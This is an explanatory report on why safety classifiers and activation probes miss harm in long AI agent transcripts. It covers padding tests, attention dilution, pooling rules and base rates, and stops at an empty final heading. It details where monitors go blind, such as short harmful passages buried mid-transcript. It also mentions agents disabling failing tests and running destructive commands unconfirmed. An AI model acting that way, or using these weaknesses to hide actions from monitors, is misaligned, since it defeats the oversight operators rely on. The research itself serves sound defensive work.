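# How content classifiers fail on long agent transcripts

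## What do content classifiers judge, and how does an agent transcript differ from a chat?

A content classifier is an automated system that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Companies that offer AI models run classifiers alongside them. One may check what a user types before the model receives it, and another may check what the model writes before the user reads it. A label of "harmful" can block the request, stop an answer partway through, or send the case to a human reviewer. Most of these classifiers were built for chatbots, where they judge a prompt, a reply, or a short exchange.

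AI models now also work as agents. An agent uses tools to carry out a task, such as by running commands, opening files and fetching web pages, until it judges the task finished. The full record of this run, called an agent transcript, can contain hundreds of actions and hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Operators want to know whether anything harmful happened during the run, but most of the classifiers available to them were built for chat.

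### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to output a safety label. One well-known guard model is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. In the example on its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the input is a question about making a bomb and the output is "unsafe" followed by S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model that takes a longer input, containing a task definition, a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation so far. It labels only the user's latest message or the assistant's latest reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and uses everything earlier as context.

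An activation probe does not read text at all. When a language model processes a token it produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what the model has computed at that point, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. The probe takes the activation vector x of each token from one middle layer, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages the results over all n tokens:

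score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·x + b )

Here b is a learned constant and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The watched model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues put the saving over a language-model classifier at more than 10,000-fold.

A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to judge a text and no special training for the job. The operator attaches the text to the instructions and reads the verdict from the model's answer. Some products fall between a prompted classifier and a guard model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy the operator supplies at run time. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still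 do better, and that reasoning through a policy is slow and takes a lot of compute. Internally, it therefore uses smaller classifiers to select what its own policy-reasoning model reads. Kramár and colleagues build a similar cascade, in which a probe settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a large model.

### From a score to a decision

Most verdicts are based on a numerical score. A probe produces a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A guard model rates "safe" and "unsafe" as possible continuations and prints the word with the higher rating, though an operator may never look at the ratings. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) uses the gap between the two ratings to measure how close a guard model came to giving the opposite answer.

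A classifier that scores every token also needs a pooling rule, which turns the many scores into one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives an unusually explicit one. After each token of a reply, its guard model estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm if the estimate reaches 0.975 at a single token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row, and later scores cannot cancel the alarm. The higher threshold lets the guard react to harmful answers only a few tokens long, while the lower one is meant for answers that become harmful gradually.

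A small invented test shows how to count the errors. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 71% here. Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on English replies from an in-house test set.

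All of these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and false positives, and how to balance the two is a policy choice. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight the false positive rate on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC can fail to show an important problem on new kinds of input. If every score on long texts dropped by the same amount, the ranking among those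 texts and their AUROC would stay the same, but a classifier with a fixed threshold might stop flagging any of them.

### What the classifiers learned from

The published descriptions of training data fairly consistently describe chat. Meta built Llama Guard 4 on the data of two predecessors plus additional multilingual and multi-image samples. The model card for one of those predecessors, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes single-turn and multi-turn conversations between a human and an AI. The Qwen Team used about 1.19 million samples, 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. Lenin and colleagues used 584,575 replies, each paired with the prompt it answers.

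Few cards state how long the samples are, but training settings give an upper bound. *SentGuard* (2026) reports a maximum training sequence length of 2,048 tokens for its guard model, which checks replies sentence by sentence. NVIDIA (2025) lists a context length of up to 8,000 tokens for one of its guard models. Kramár and colleagues also trained their probes on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens, because training on long inputs required 22 times the resources. Chen and colleagues say that developers train and evaluate guard models almost exclusively on short text.

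Such data is regular in where the harm starts as well as in length. Of the 144,721 unsafe replies in the main training set of Lenin and colleagues, 98% are harmful from the first token. A guard model can do well on data like that by judging only the prompt. To test for this shortcut, the team built pairs in which one prompt has both a safe and an unsafe reply. A guard trained on the conventional data got only 13.9% of the pairs right. The team had to add 106,043 corrective examples, and in half of the unsafe ones the harm starts partway through the reply. A guard that judges only the prompt would do badly on agent transcripts, where the opening request is usually innocent and any problem comes later.

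Public tests have the same format as the training data. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared guard models on 7,232 single prompts, without assistant replies. It lists multi-turn conversations and tool calls as areas that still need evaluation.

### Inside an agent transcript

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, divide the work of a coding agent into sessions, requests and steps. A session is the whole interaction and keeps one growing history. Within it the user makes one or more requests, and the agent answers each with a loop of steps. In a step the model reads the history so far and calls a tool, and the result joins the history for the next step. (Occasionally a step contains several calls; the average in their data is 1.2.)

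The following invented session has one request and five steps. The token counts are invented as well, but plausible.

| Part | Who or what produced the text | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Developer of the agent | Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 9,000 |
| Request | User | A wish to have a library's opening hours in 24-hour format | 20 |
| Step 1 | Model, search tool | A search for the current format; a list of three files | 190 |
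| Step 2 | Model, file system | A command to open one file; the code in it | 2,630 |
| Step 3 | Model, outside website | A request for a software manual; the text of the page | 4,140 |
| Step 4 | Model, editing tool | A change to one line; a confirmation | 240 |
| Step 5 | Model, test program | A command to run the tests; a log that mentions two "killed" processes | 3,430 |
| Closing message | Model | A report that the hours now appear in the new format | 90 |

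Only the request and the closing message look like chat. Together they make up 110 of 19,740 tokens, about half a percent.

Real sessions are often much longer. Zhu and colleagues logged 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median session had 25 tool calls, but one in ten had at least 176, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens of history and received fewer than a thousand new ones. Long sessions contribute most of the steps, so the typical session probably stays well short of 119,000 tokens. But a classifier that runs on the full history at every step would have to process at least that many tokens at about half of the steps.

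Agents in controlled tests produce transcripts of roughly similar length. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of 39 to 42 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and 70 to 74 for one with 550 billion. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens in runs capped at 100 steps.

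*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with about 2 million tool calls. That is roughly 110 calls per session, close to the mean of 101 in the data of Zhu and colleagues. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because neither group is a random sample of users. One is largely a research team's own work, and the other consists of early adopters who agreed to public logging. More than 45% of the calls in SWE-chat are shell commands. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 355,942 tool calls and 41,622 written replies by the agent in an earlier release of the same collection, or between eight and nine calls per reply.

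An agent session may not have a single, complete transcript. When the history nears the model's context limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, which Zhu and colleagues saw in 9.7% of sessions. A classifier that then reads the model's current history gets the summary instead of the original events. Agents also hand tasks to subagents, which leave their own transcripts. This happened at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat.

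### Three types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Three types are worth distinguishing because they cause different problems. Below, x is a text and y is its correct label.

- Changed inputs (covariate shift): the mix of texts, P(x), is different, but any given text still deserves the same label.
- Changed base rate (label shift): the share of harmful texts, P(y), is different, but harmful texts and harmless texts each look as they did before.
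- Changed meaning of the label (concept shift): the relation P(y|x) is different, so the same text now deserves another label.

Agent transcripts can be far longer than the inputs a classifier was trained on. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, at least 90 times the length of the longest attack in training. Accuracy on the original test set does not show how well a classifier will work on inputs so different from its training data. One hazard is dilution, in which the classifier fails to detect harmful text as that text becomes a smaller share of the input.

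Agent transcripts also differ from chats in how much code, logs and other machine-readable text they contain. Lenin and colleagues list false alarms that their guard raised over single words in ordinary replies, including "shoot" in the context of photography and "kill" in "kill the lights". A test log full of killed processes and aborted jobs contains many more such words, though how often they cause false alarms has to be measured.

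Agent transcripts also contain text from third parties, while chat classifiers are typically designed for two authors. The template for WildGuard, a guard model that Artificial Analysis tested, has one slot for the user and one for the assistant, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* takes a prompt, an optional image and an optional response. A web page that the agent fetched comes from neither the user nor the assistant. If the operator puts it in the user's slot, the classifier may flag the user for a stranger's words. Leaving it out removes whatever the agent was reacting to from the classifier's input.

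The base rate shifts because training sets contain far more harm than real traffic does. About 30% of the replies in the main training set of Lenin and colleagues are unsafe, as are half of the replies in the corrective set. When only the base rate falls, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision drops sharply. If the classifier from the table above reads 100,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 harmless texts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A long transcript makes this worse when the classifier checks every step, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

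The ratio of safe to unsafe training samples also affects which borderline cases a guard model flags. The Qwen Team began with equal numbers of each, and when it doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe samples, the model started to pass borderline cases that it had previously flagged. The team's report later contradicts this by describing a model trained with extra safe samples as the stricter one, but the first account is more plausible. So a developer who retrains a classifier on realistic agent traffic, which is nearly all harmless, should expect it to become more lenient unless they also adjust the threshold.

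Harm spread over several steps counts as a change in the meaning of the label. An agent may read a file that contains an access token at step 12 and write the token into a public log at step 60. Neither step contains a harmful sentence, and each could be correct in another session. If a classifier reads the transcript in pieces, the correct label for step 60 depends on text outside the piece. A classifier that takes the whole transcript as input formally faces only a new kind of x.

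### Judging content and judging actions

A content classifier judges whether a text is harmful to have or to read, such as instructions for a weapon, a threat or someone's medical records. With agents, the question is more often whether an action was acceptable, which is hard to tell from the text of the action alone. A command that deletes a folder reads the same whether or not the user asked for it. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 252,557 sessions of deployed agents for undesirable behaviour. It gives examples in which the agent may well complete its task but disables a failing test so that the suite passes, or runs a destructive command without confirmation. Such behaviour may be much more common than harmful content in coding sessions, which would make the base rate higher. The paper's counts can't show whether it is, because the search stops by default after 50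 cases per benchmark.

Builders of content classifiers have mostly been open about their products' limits. Lenin and colleagues declare tool calls and actions out of scope, except as text in a reply. One of Llama Guard 4's 14 harm categories, code interpreter abuse, deals with tool calls, but Meta's published accuracy figures average over only the other 13.

Operators and researchers still apply these classifiers to agents. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent transcripts, 497 of them unsafe, and human reviewers checked every label. In one unsafe case, an agent skips a verification step and posts an unconfirmed summary to a chat server. Llama Guard 4 flagged 30.9% of the unsafe transcripts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.8%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% (two transcripts). The transcripts average nine turns and just under 4,000 tokens, so extreme length cannot be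 the main reason for the low detection rates. A likelier reason is that posting an unconfirmed summary breaks none of the rules these models learned, so many of the misses may be correct under the models' own policies.

Guard models made for agents catch more unsafe transcripts, but they also flag many safe ones. AgentDoG, the best of them on this test, reached a recall of 88.9%. Its precision of 59.2% implies that it also flagged about 60% of the safe transcripts.

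## Do guard models trained on short text miss harm in long inputs?

Most guard models trained on short text miss a short harmful passage inside a long harmless text. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for 13 guard models on inputs of up to 32,768 words. On average, the models flagged 73% of harmful inputs at 256 words and 23% at 32,768 words. The average counts two of the models, both versions of Qwen3Guard, twice because they can also answer "controversial", which the team scored once as unsafe and once as safe.

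### How the padding test works

A padding test places a short labelled sample inside long harmless text and checks whether the guard model's label changes. A guard model that flags a threat when it appears alone should also flag an encyclopedia article with the same threat pasted into it, because the article now contains everything that made the threat harmful.

Chen and colleagues took their samples from 17 public safety benchmarks, whose prompts and replies average between 8 and 272 words. For filler, they cut 500,000 English Wikipedia articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. They ran a set of guard models on every chunk, once as a prompt and once as a reply, and threw out any chunk that any model flagged in either role.

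Each input is a harmful or harmless sample placed in filler text that is either random or close in topic to the sample. The inputs come in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words (somewhat over 40,000 tokens). The sample sits at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. Each length has 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs, for a total of 30,400. Safe recall is the share of harmless inputs that a model labels safe, so the false positive rate is one minus safe recall.

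### Recall falls early, and not always steadily

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 81 to 80 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 | 85 to 95 |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 92 to 85 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 93 to 99 |
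| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 | 84 to 57 |
| Mean of all 15 settings | 73 | 61 | 44 | 31 | 23 | 87 to 88 |

The first five columns of numbers show unsafe recall, and all figures are percentages. Mean recall falls by 50 points in total, with 29 points lost by 4,096 words. An agent transcript can exceed that length within a few steps.

The models differ a lot in how well they handle long inputs. The most robust, OpenAI's policy-reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, lost 15 points, about 10 of them in the last doubling of length. PolyGuard started highest, at 92%, and still flagged 74% of harmful inputs at 16,384 words and 50% at 32,768. ShieldGemma labelled every input safe at both of those lengths. Accuracy on short text is a poor predictor of accuracy on long text. WildGuard did better than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 256 words but caught only 2 of 2,200 harmful inputs at 32,768.

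Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic in all 15 settings, but their table contradicts this. NemotronGuard V2's lowest listed recall is 17%, at 4,096 words, and its recall then rises to 25% at the longest length. That increase represents 176 more harmful inputs caught, too many to attribute to noise. NemotronGuard V3's recall rises by about 3 points between 16,384 and 32,768 words. Llama Guard 4 also improves, but by only seven inputs. Average recall still falls at every listed length, so the general conclusion holds, but a developer can't treat a model's recall at one length as a lower or upper bound on its recall at others.

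Safe recall rose in 11 settings, by 8 points on average, and fell in four. The falls had more to do with formatting than with safety. Together, these changes nearly cancel out (the paper's text gives a mean change of −1.3 points, but the rows of its table average +1.3). So most of these models became more likely to answer "safe" whatever the input contained. In Qwen3Guard's strict setting, for example, the false positive rate fell from 15% to 5% while the miss rate rose from 12% to 67%.

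This pattern would occur if all scores drifted towards "safe" as inputs got longer while the threshold stayed fixed. An operator could then recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold for long inputs. How much is unknown, because it also depends on how far the scores of harmless inputs moved, and Chen and colleagues analysed scores only for harmful inputs.

Position also matters, especially in longer inputs. At 256 words, models flagged harmful prompts at the start or end of the input about 7 percentage points more often than those in between. At 16,384 words, the gap was 31 points. For harmful replies, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and models detected them best at the start at every length. At 32,768 words, the end of a prompt lost much of its advantage. These gaps matter for agent transcripts because nearly every step is somewhere in the middle. Filler on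 a related topic improved detection by only 2 to 4 points.

Other groups, using different methods, have also found that models detect harm less well in longer text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens. Recall fell as the lists grew and the harmful sentences became sparser, even though the task forced the models to consider individual sentences. None of these models had been fine-tuned as a guard, so guard training can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, report that existing guard models that work on short replies do worse on long ones.

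### Answers with no readable verdict

A guard model has to print its label in a fixed format. On long inputs, some models print something that the surrounding software can't interpret. At 32,768 words, this happened on 40% of inputs for WildGuard, 36% for NemotronGuard V3, 7% for NemotronGuard V2, 6.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and less than 0.3% for every other model.

Chen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong whatever the true label, so it becomes a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a harmless one. Safe recall fell only for the four models that had a problem with unreadable answers. WildGuard's drop from 84% to 57% therefore doesn't mean that it started labeling Wikipedia articles as harmful.

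The same rule also makes some of the recall figures look worse. At the longest length, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdict was missing for 6.5% of inputs, or 247 in total. If all of them were harmful, they would account for 11 of the 15 points of recall that the model lost. An operator's software can detect a missing verdict immediately and retry, block the text or pass it to a reviewer, but it can't distinguish a wrong "safe" from a correct one.

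### Dilution or length?

As a padded input grows, the guard model has more text to process, and the harmful sample makes up a smaller share of it. Either change could cause the misses. To separate them, Chen and colleagues filled control inputs entirely with copies of the harmful sample. A 32,768-word control input is as long as its padded counterpart, but all of it is harmful. If length alone caused the misses, recall should fall about as far on the control inputs as on the padded ones.

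Recall fell much less on the repeated samples, from 85% to 68% (18 points), than on the padded inputs, where it fell from 76% to 25% (51 points). These averages cover only the 13 settings that remain without the two loose ones, so they differ slightly from the 73% and 23% above. By simple subtraction, dilution accounts for 33 points, or about two thirds of the loss on padded inputs.

That split is only approximate. Repetition gives a model hundreds of chances to detect the same harmful text, including at the start and end of the input, where detection works best. A single passage gives it only one chance, so length may reduce detection of that passage more than the control suggests. Some effects of length also have simpler causes than attention. Chen and colleagues mention context-window limits, and *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a guard whose 256-token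 limit cut off the part of a long input that it was supposed to check.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the padded inputs by the share of words that belonged to the harmful sample. Where that share was at least half, models flagged 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful replies. Where it was under half a percent, they flagged 32% and 34%. This is weaker evidence than the control, since only long inputs can have such a small harmful share, but it does identify a share at which models missed most of the harmful samples.

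### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues propose that dilution occurs because the model gives less attention to the harmful text, which shrinks its preference for "unsafe" over "safe" until the verdict flips.

Attention is how a language model combines information from different parts of a text. Every layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. When the model processes a token, each head gives every token up to that point a score e and converts the scores into weights:

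weight of token i = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

This conversion is called softmax. The sum in the denominator runs over all n tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of what the tokens contain. Each filler token adds to the denominator, which slightly reduces the weight of every other token.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest scores in an attention head differ by at most δ, no token can have a weight above exp(δ)/n, where n is the number of tokens. This limit approaches zero as n grows. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they measured an average δ of 5.7 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Since exp(5.7) is about 300, a head with that spread can give one token at most 7.5% of its weight at 4,000 tokens and 0.75% at 40,000. But the widest spread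 they found was 14.8, and exp(14.8) is in the millions, so the limit doesn't constrain that head at these lengths. The proof shows that dilution must eventually set in, but whether it does so within 32,768 words has to be measured.

Chen and colleagues measured how much attention six guard models gave to a harmful sample in filler text. They added up the attention weight that the last input token, where the model produces its verdict, gave to the sample, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that weight fell by a factor of 3 to 5 and shifted to the filler. The share of the text taken up by a sample of fixed size falls by a factor of 128 over the same range, so the models still gave the sample far more attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly. When the input consisted of repeated copies of the harmful sample, attention to the harmful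 text rose with length.

The margin is the gap between a model's ratings for "unsafe" and "safe", and it is positive when the model answers "unsafe". With padding, the margin on harmful inputs shrank in all six models, and in several of them it fell below zero for many of the inputs. With repeated copies, the margin showed no systematic shift. This fits poorly with the 18-point loss in the control. The most likely explanation is that most of that loss came from models outside the six, such as those that ran into their context limits.

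The margin determines the verdict almost by definition, so the proposal's main claim is that attention and margin are linked.

To check whether attention, margin and recall move together, Chen and colleagues measured the six models at eight lengths each, for 48 data points, and statistically removed the effect of length. The remaining correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They describe this as consistency and do not claim strict causality. More caution is warranted because the eight points from each model are not independent observations. Also, if some models attend more to harmful text and flag more of it at every length, that would produce a correlation even if dilution had no effect.

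### Do the interventions establish cause?

Diluted attention doesn't necessarily cause a guard model to miss harm. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard the content of filler tokens, leaving a weaker copy of the useful signal, and a later normalisation step can restore its strength. Showing that dilution causes misses requires intervening on the attention and checking whether the verdict changes.

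Chen and colleagues ran two interventions on harmful inputs of 8,192 words and more. When they hid all the filler from the model, leaving only the harmful sample and the fixed template around it, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead hid the sample and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall dropped to 24%. The filler therefore suppresses detection of a passage that the model can otherwise recognise, and shortening the visible text does not help by itself. This is good causal evidence for dilution of the input, but weaker evidence about the role of attention in particular, because hiding the filler changes everything the model computes.

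The 48% starting point is higher than the roughly 40% that the main results imply for the same six models at those lengths. The models also still answered "unsafe" on 24% of inputs when the harmful sample was not visible to them. That is not far above their average false positive rate of about 16% on harmless inputs at the longest length, so some of the recall on long inputs probably comes from inputs the models would have flagged even without the harmful sample.

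The other intervention changes attention directly. The top 5% of heads carry between 28% and 52% of the attention to harmful text, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful sample over the filler at all lengths, and multiplied the weight these heads gave to the sample at the last token. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a factor of two, 3.8 points with a factor of four and 6.4 points with a factor of eight. The same change to randomly chosen heads did not help.

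These heads play a causal role, but apparently a modest one. The eightfold boost is larger than the three- to fivefold loss of attention it is meant to offset, yet it recovers less than a third of what hiding the filler recovers. Much of the damage must happen elsewhere, which could be in the other 95% of heads or earlier in the computation. The boost applies only to the last token, and by then the model has already mixed information from the filler into its internal representation of the text.

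The experiments show that strengthening the heads helps, but they also leave open whether a guard model needs them. There is evidence that general language models do. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), switching off a small set of such heads sharply reduced a model's ability to find a planted sentence, while switching off random other heads did not.

A different task provides a stronger test of the attention step. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the one document in a collection that answers a query. When the input grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the correct document's share of the output of a key attention layer fell from 91% to 1%, and the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 0.2%.

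They then changed the softmax itself, multiplying all scores by s·log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a constant. If the correct document scores Δ higher than a typical wrong one, its weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which no longer shrinks towards zero as N grows, provided that sΔ is greater than 1. A model trained with this change reached about 17% accuracy at 10,000 documents, close to the 20% of a conventional search model built from the same base. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 57%. Here a change aimed only at dilution of attention restored much of the lost performance, which makes a good case that it was the main cause. Naming a document is a different job from giving a safety verdict, though, and nobody has shown the same for guard models. The nearest equivalent is one of the remedies that Chen and colleagues propose, which sharpens attention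 in the selected heads.

### Chat, code and Chinese as filler

Agent transcripts contain little text that resembles Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the six guard models from the attention analysis, using 800 samples and three other fillers: real chatbot conversations, source code in several programming languages, and Chinese Wikipedia. The table shows mean unsafe recall for each filler. The English Wikipedia figures are averages for the same six models from the main results.

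| Filler | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 79% | 29% | −50 |
| Conversations | 69% | 27% | −41 |
| Source code | 84% | 49% | −35 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 39% | −33 |

Recall falls substantially with every filler, so the effect is not limited to English encyclopedia text. The drop is smaller with the three new fillers. With code, the models still catch about half of the harmful samples at the longest length, perhaps because a harmful request in plain language stands out from code. This is mildly encouraging for coding agents. But each recall figure is based on only about 50 harmful samples, so the differences among the three new fillers may well be due to chance.

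### Is short training to blame?

Chen and colleagues didn't retrain any model on longer text, so their results can't confirm that these models fail on long inputs because they were trained on short ones. They did compare each of the six guards with the general model it was built on. Largely the same heads favoured the harmful sample in both. At 32,768 words, the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of the attention to that sample in the guard than in the base model. Safety training on short text evidently hadn't erased the ability to locate a passage in a long one, and may have strengthened it.

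The best evidence that longer training helps is indirect. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model from the software company ServiceNow, whose training data includes sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. The test set had 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and long conversations, and about half had harmful material inserted. The model flagged 96% of the harmful inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it flagged only 78% of the harmful inputs.

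The 96% figure is striking because most of the models in the padding test miss the majority of harmful inputs at a similar length. But the two tests are hard to compare, because Kasundra and colleagues built both the training data and the test, and they report no result for the same harmful material in short inputs. The high score may come from long training sequences, from harmful insertions that were easier to recognise, or from both. The retrieval experiments also give reason to doubt that training on long text fully solves the problem. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model made for long inputs, fell from 95% to 16% on the task of Gollapudi and colleagues as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents.

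### How far the result carries over to agents

Each input in the padding test is a sample from a chat benchmark with unrelated text around it, not a real agent transcript. Chen and colleagues themselves call for long-context data from natural interactions. Because of these differences, a live system's error rate could be higher or lower than the test's.

The test may be too harsh in some ways. Harm in a real session usually has related material around it, and related filler raised recall a little. An agent that does something harmful may also spend many steps on it, so the harm would take up more of the transcript than one pasted paragraph does.

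Other differences between the padding test and real transcripts suggest that the test understates how much harm guard models miss. Benchmark samples tend to be recognisably harmful on their own, whereas the harm in an agent's action may depend on earlier steps. Real transcripts are also longer. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the history at the median step was nearly three times as long as the longest input in the padding test. The test also leaves out tool calls, which pose a separate problem for models trained on chat.

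The false positive rates are the least trustworthy results, because Chen and colleagues removed every chunk of Wikipedia filler that any of their screening models flagged. They chose those screening models from the same list of guards they later tested, so the remaining filler was unlikely to trigger many false positives. Nobody screens the logs, web pages and source files in a live transcript this way.

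## What happens to activation probes when inputs grow to a million tokens?

Activation probes that average over all tokens (mean pooling) miss almost every short harmful request in a very long input. Probes that look for the highest-scoring stretch of text still detect these requests, but some raise many more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both effects in January 2026 on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A mean-pooling probe missed 99% of the attacks, while one that used short rolling windows missed 3%.

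Much of the dilution in a probe follows directly from its pooling rule, so simple arithmetic can predict when the probe will fail. Locating dilution in a guard model takes experiments, because it happens somewhere inside a large network.

### Four pooling rules

Let sⱼ be the score that a probe computes from the activations of token j. Four rules for pooling the n scores are:

- Mean: (1/n) · Σ sⱼ
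- Attention-weighted mean: Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)
- Maximum: the largest sⱼ
- Rolling window: the attention-weighted mean of every run of w consecutive tokens, of which the probe keeps the largest

Here aⱼ is another learned score that determines the token's weight. This is the same softmax that language models use in their attention heads. Probes with attention or maximum pooling usually have several heads, each with its own learned weights, and add up the results.

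Suppose a 400-token input contains a 200-token harmful passage. The probe scores each token in the passage +4 and every other token −1, and it raises an alarm if the pooled score is above 0. The same passage then appears in a 100,000-token input, where every other token again scores −1. For the attention-weighted mean, assume each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Pooling rule | 400 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
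|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.99 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 3.76 | −0.81 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | 4 | 4 |

The mean score falls to 0 at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it is −0.99, almost the same as for an entirely harmless input. Attention weights delay this decline but don't prevent it. Each harmful token would need about 125 times the weight of a harmless one to keep the pooled score above 0 at 100,000 tokens, and about 1,250 times at a million. Training only on short inputs doesn't push a probe toward such extreme weights, because a factor of 20 already works very well at 400 tokens.

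Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had described the problem in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Their mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed 0.6% of the main model's computation. The same kind of probe did much better when they changed only how it pooled scores at test time. The new rule keeps a moving average, weighting each token's score and the previous average equally, and takes the highest value the average reaches.

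### How a maximum causes false alarms

Taking the maximum solves dilution but creates the opposite problem. Suppose that one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and that tokens behave independently. The chance that a harmless input of a million tokens contains at least one such token is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The same probe would raise a false alarm on only 1% of inputs with 10,000 tokens, so a developer who tested it only on short text would not see the problem. To get the rate down to 1% at a million tokens, the developer would need a threshold that only one harmless token in 100 million exceeds. These figures assume that token scores are independent. In real text, high scores tend to cluster, for instance in a file about network security, so fewer inputs raise a false alarm for a given number of high-scoring tokens.

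Averaging over a short window removes isolated spikes. If harmless tokens score −1 and all tokens in a window have equal weight, a single token must score above 9 to raise a ten-token window's average above 0. With the moving average that Cunningham and colleagues used, a single token only needs to score just above 1, so that method behaves much more like taking the maximum token score. A rolling window still takes the maximum over nearly as many windows as there are tokens, so its false positive rate should also rise with length, but more slowly.

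### The Gemini study

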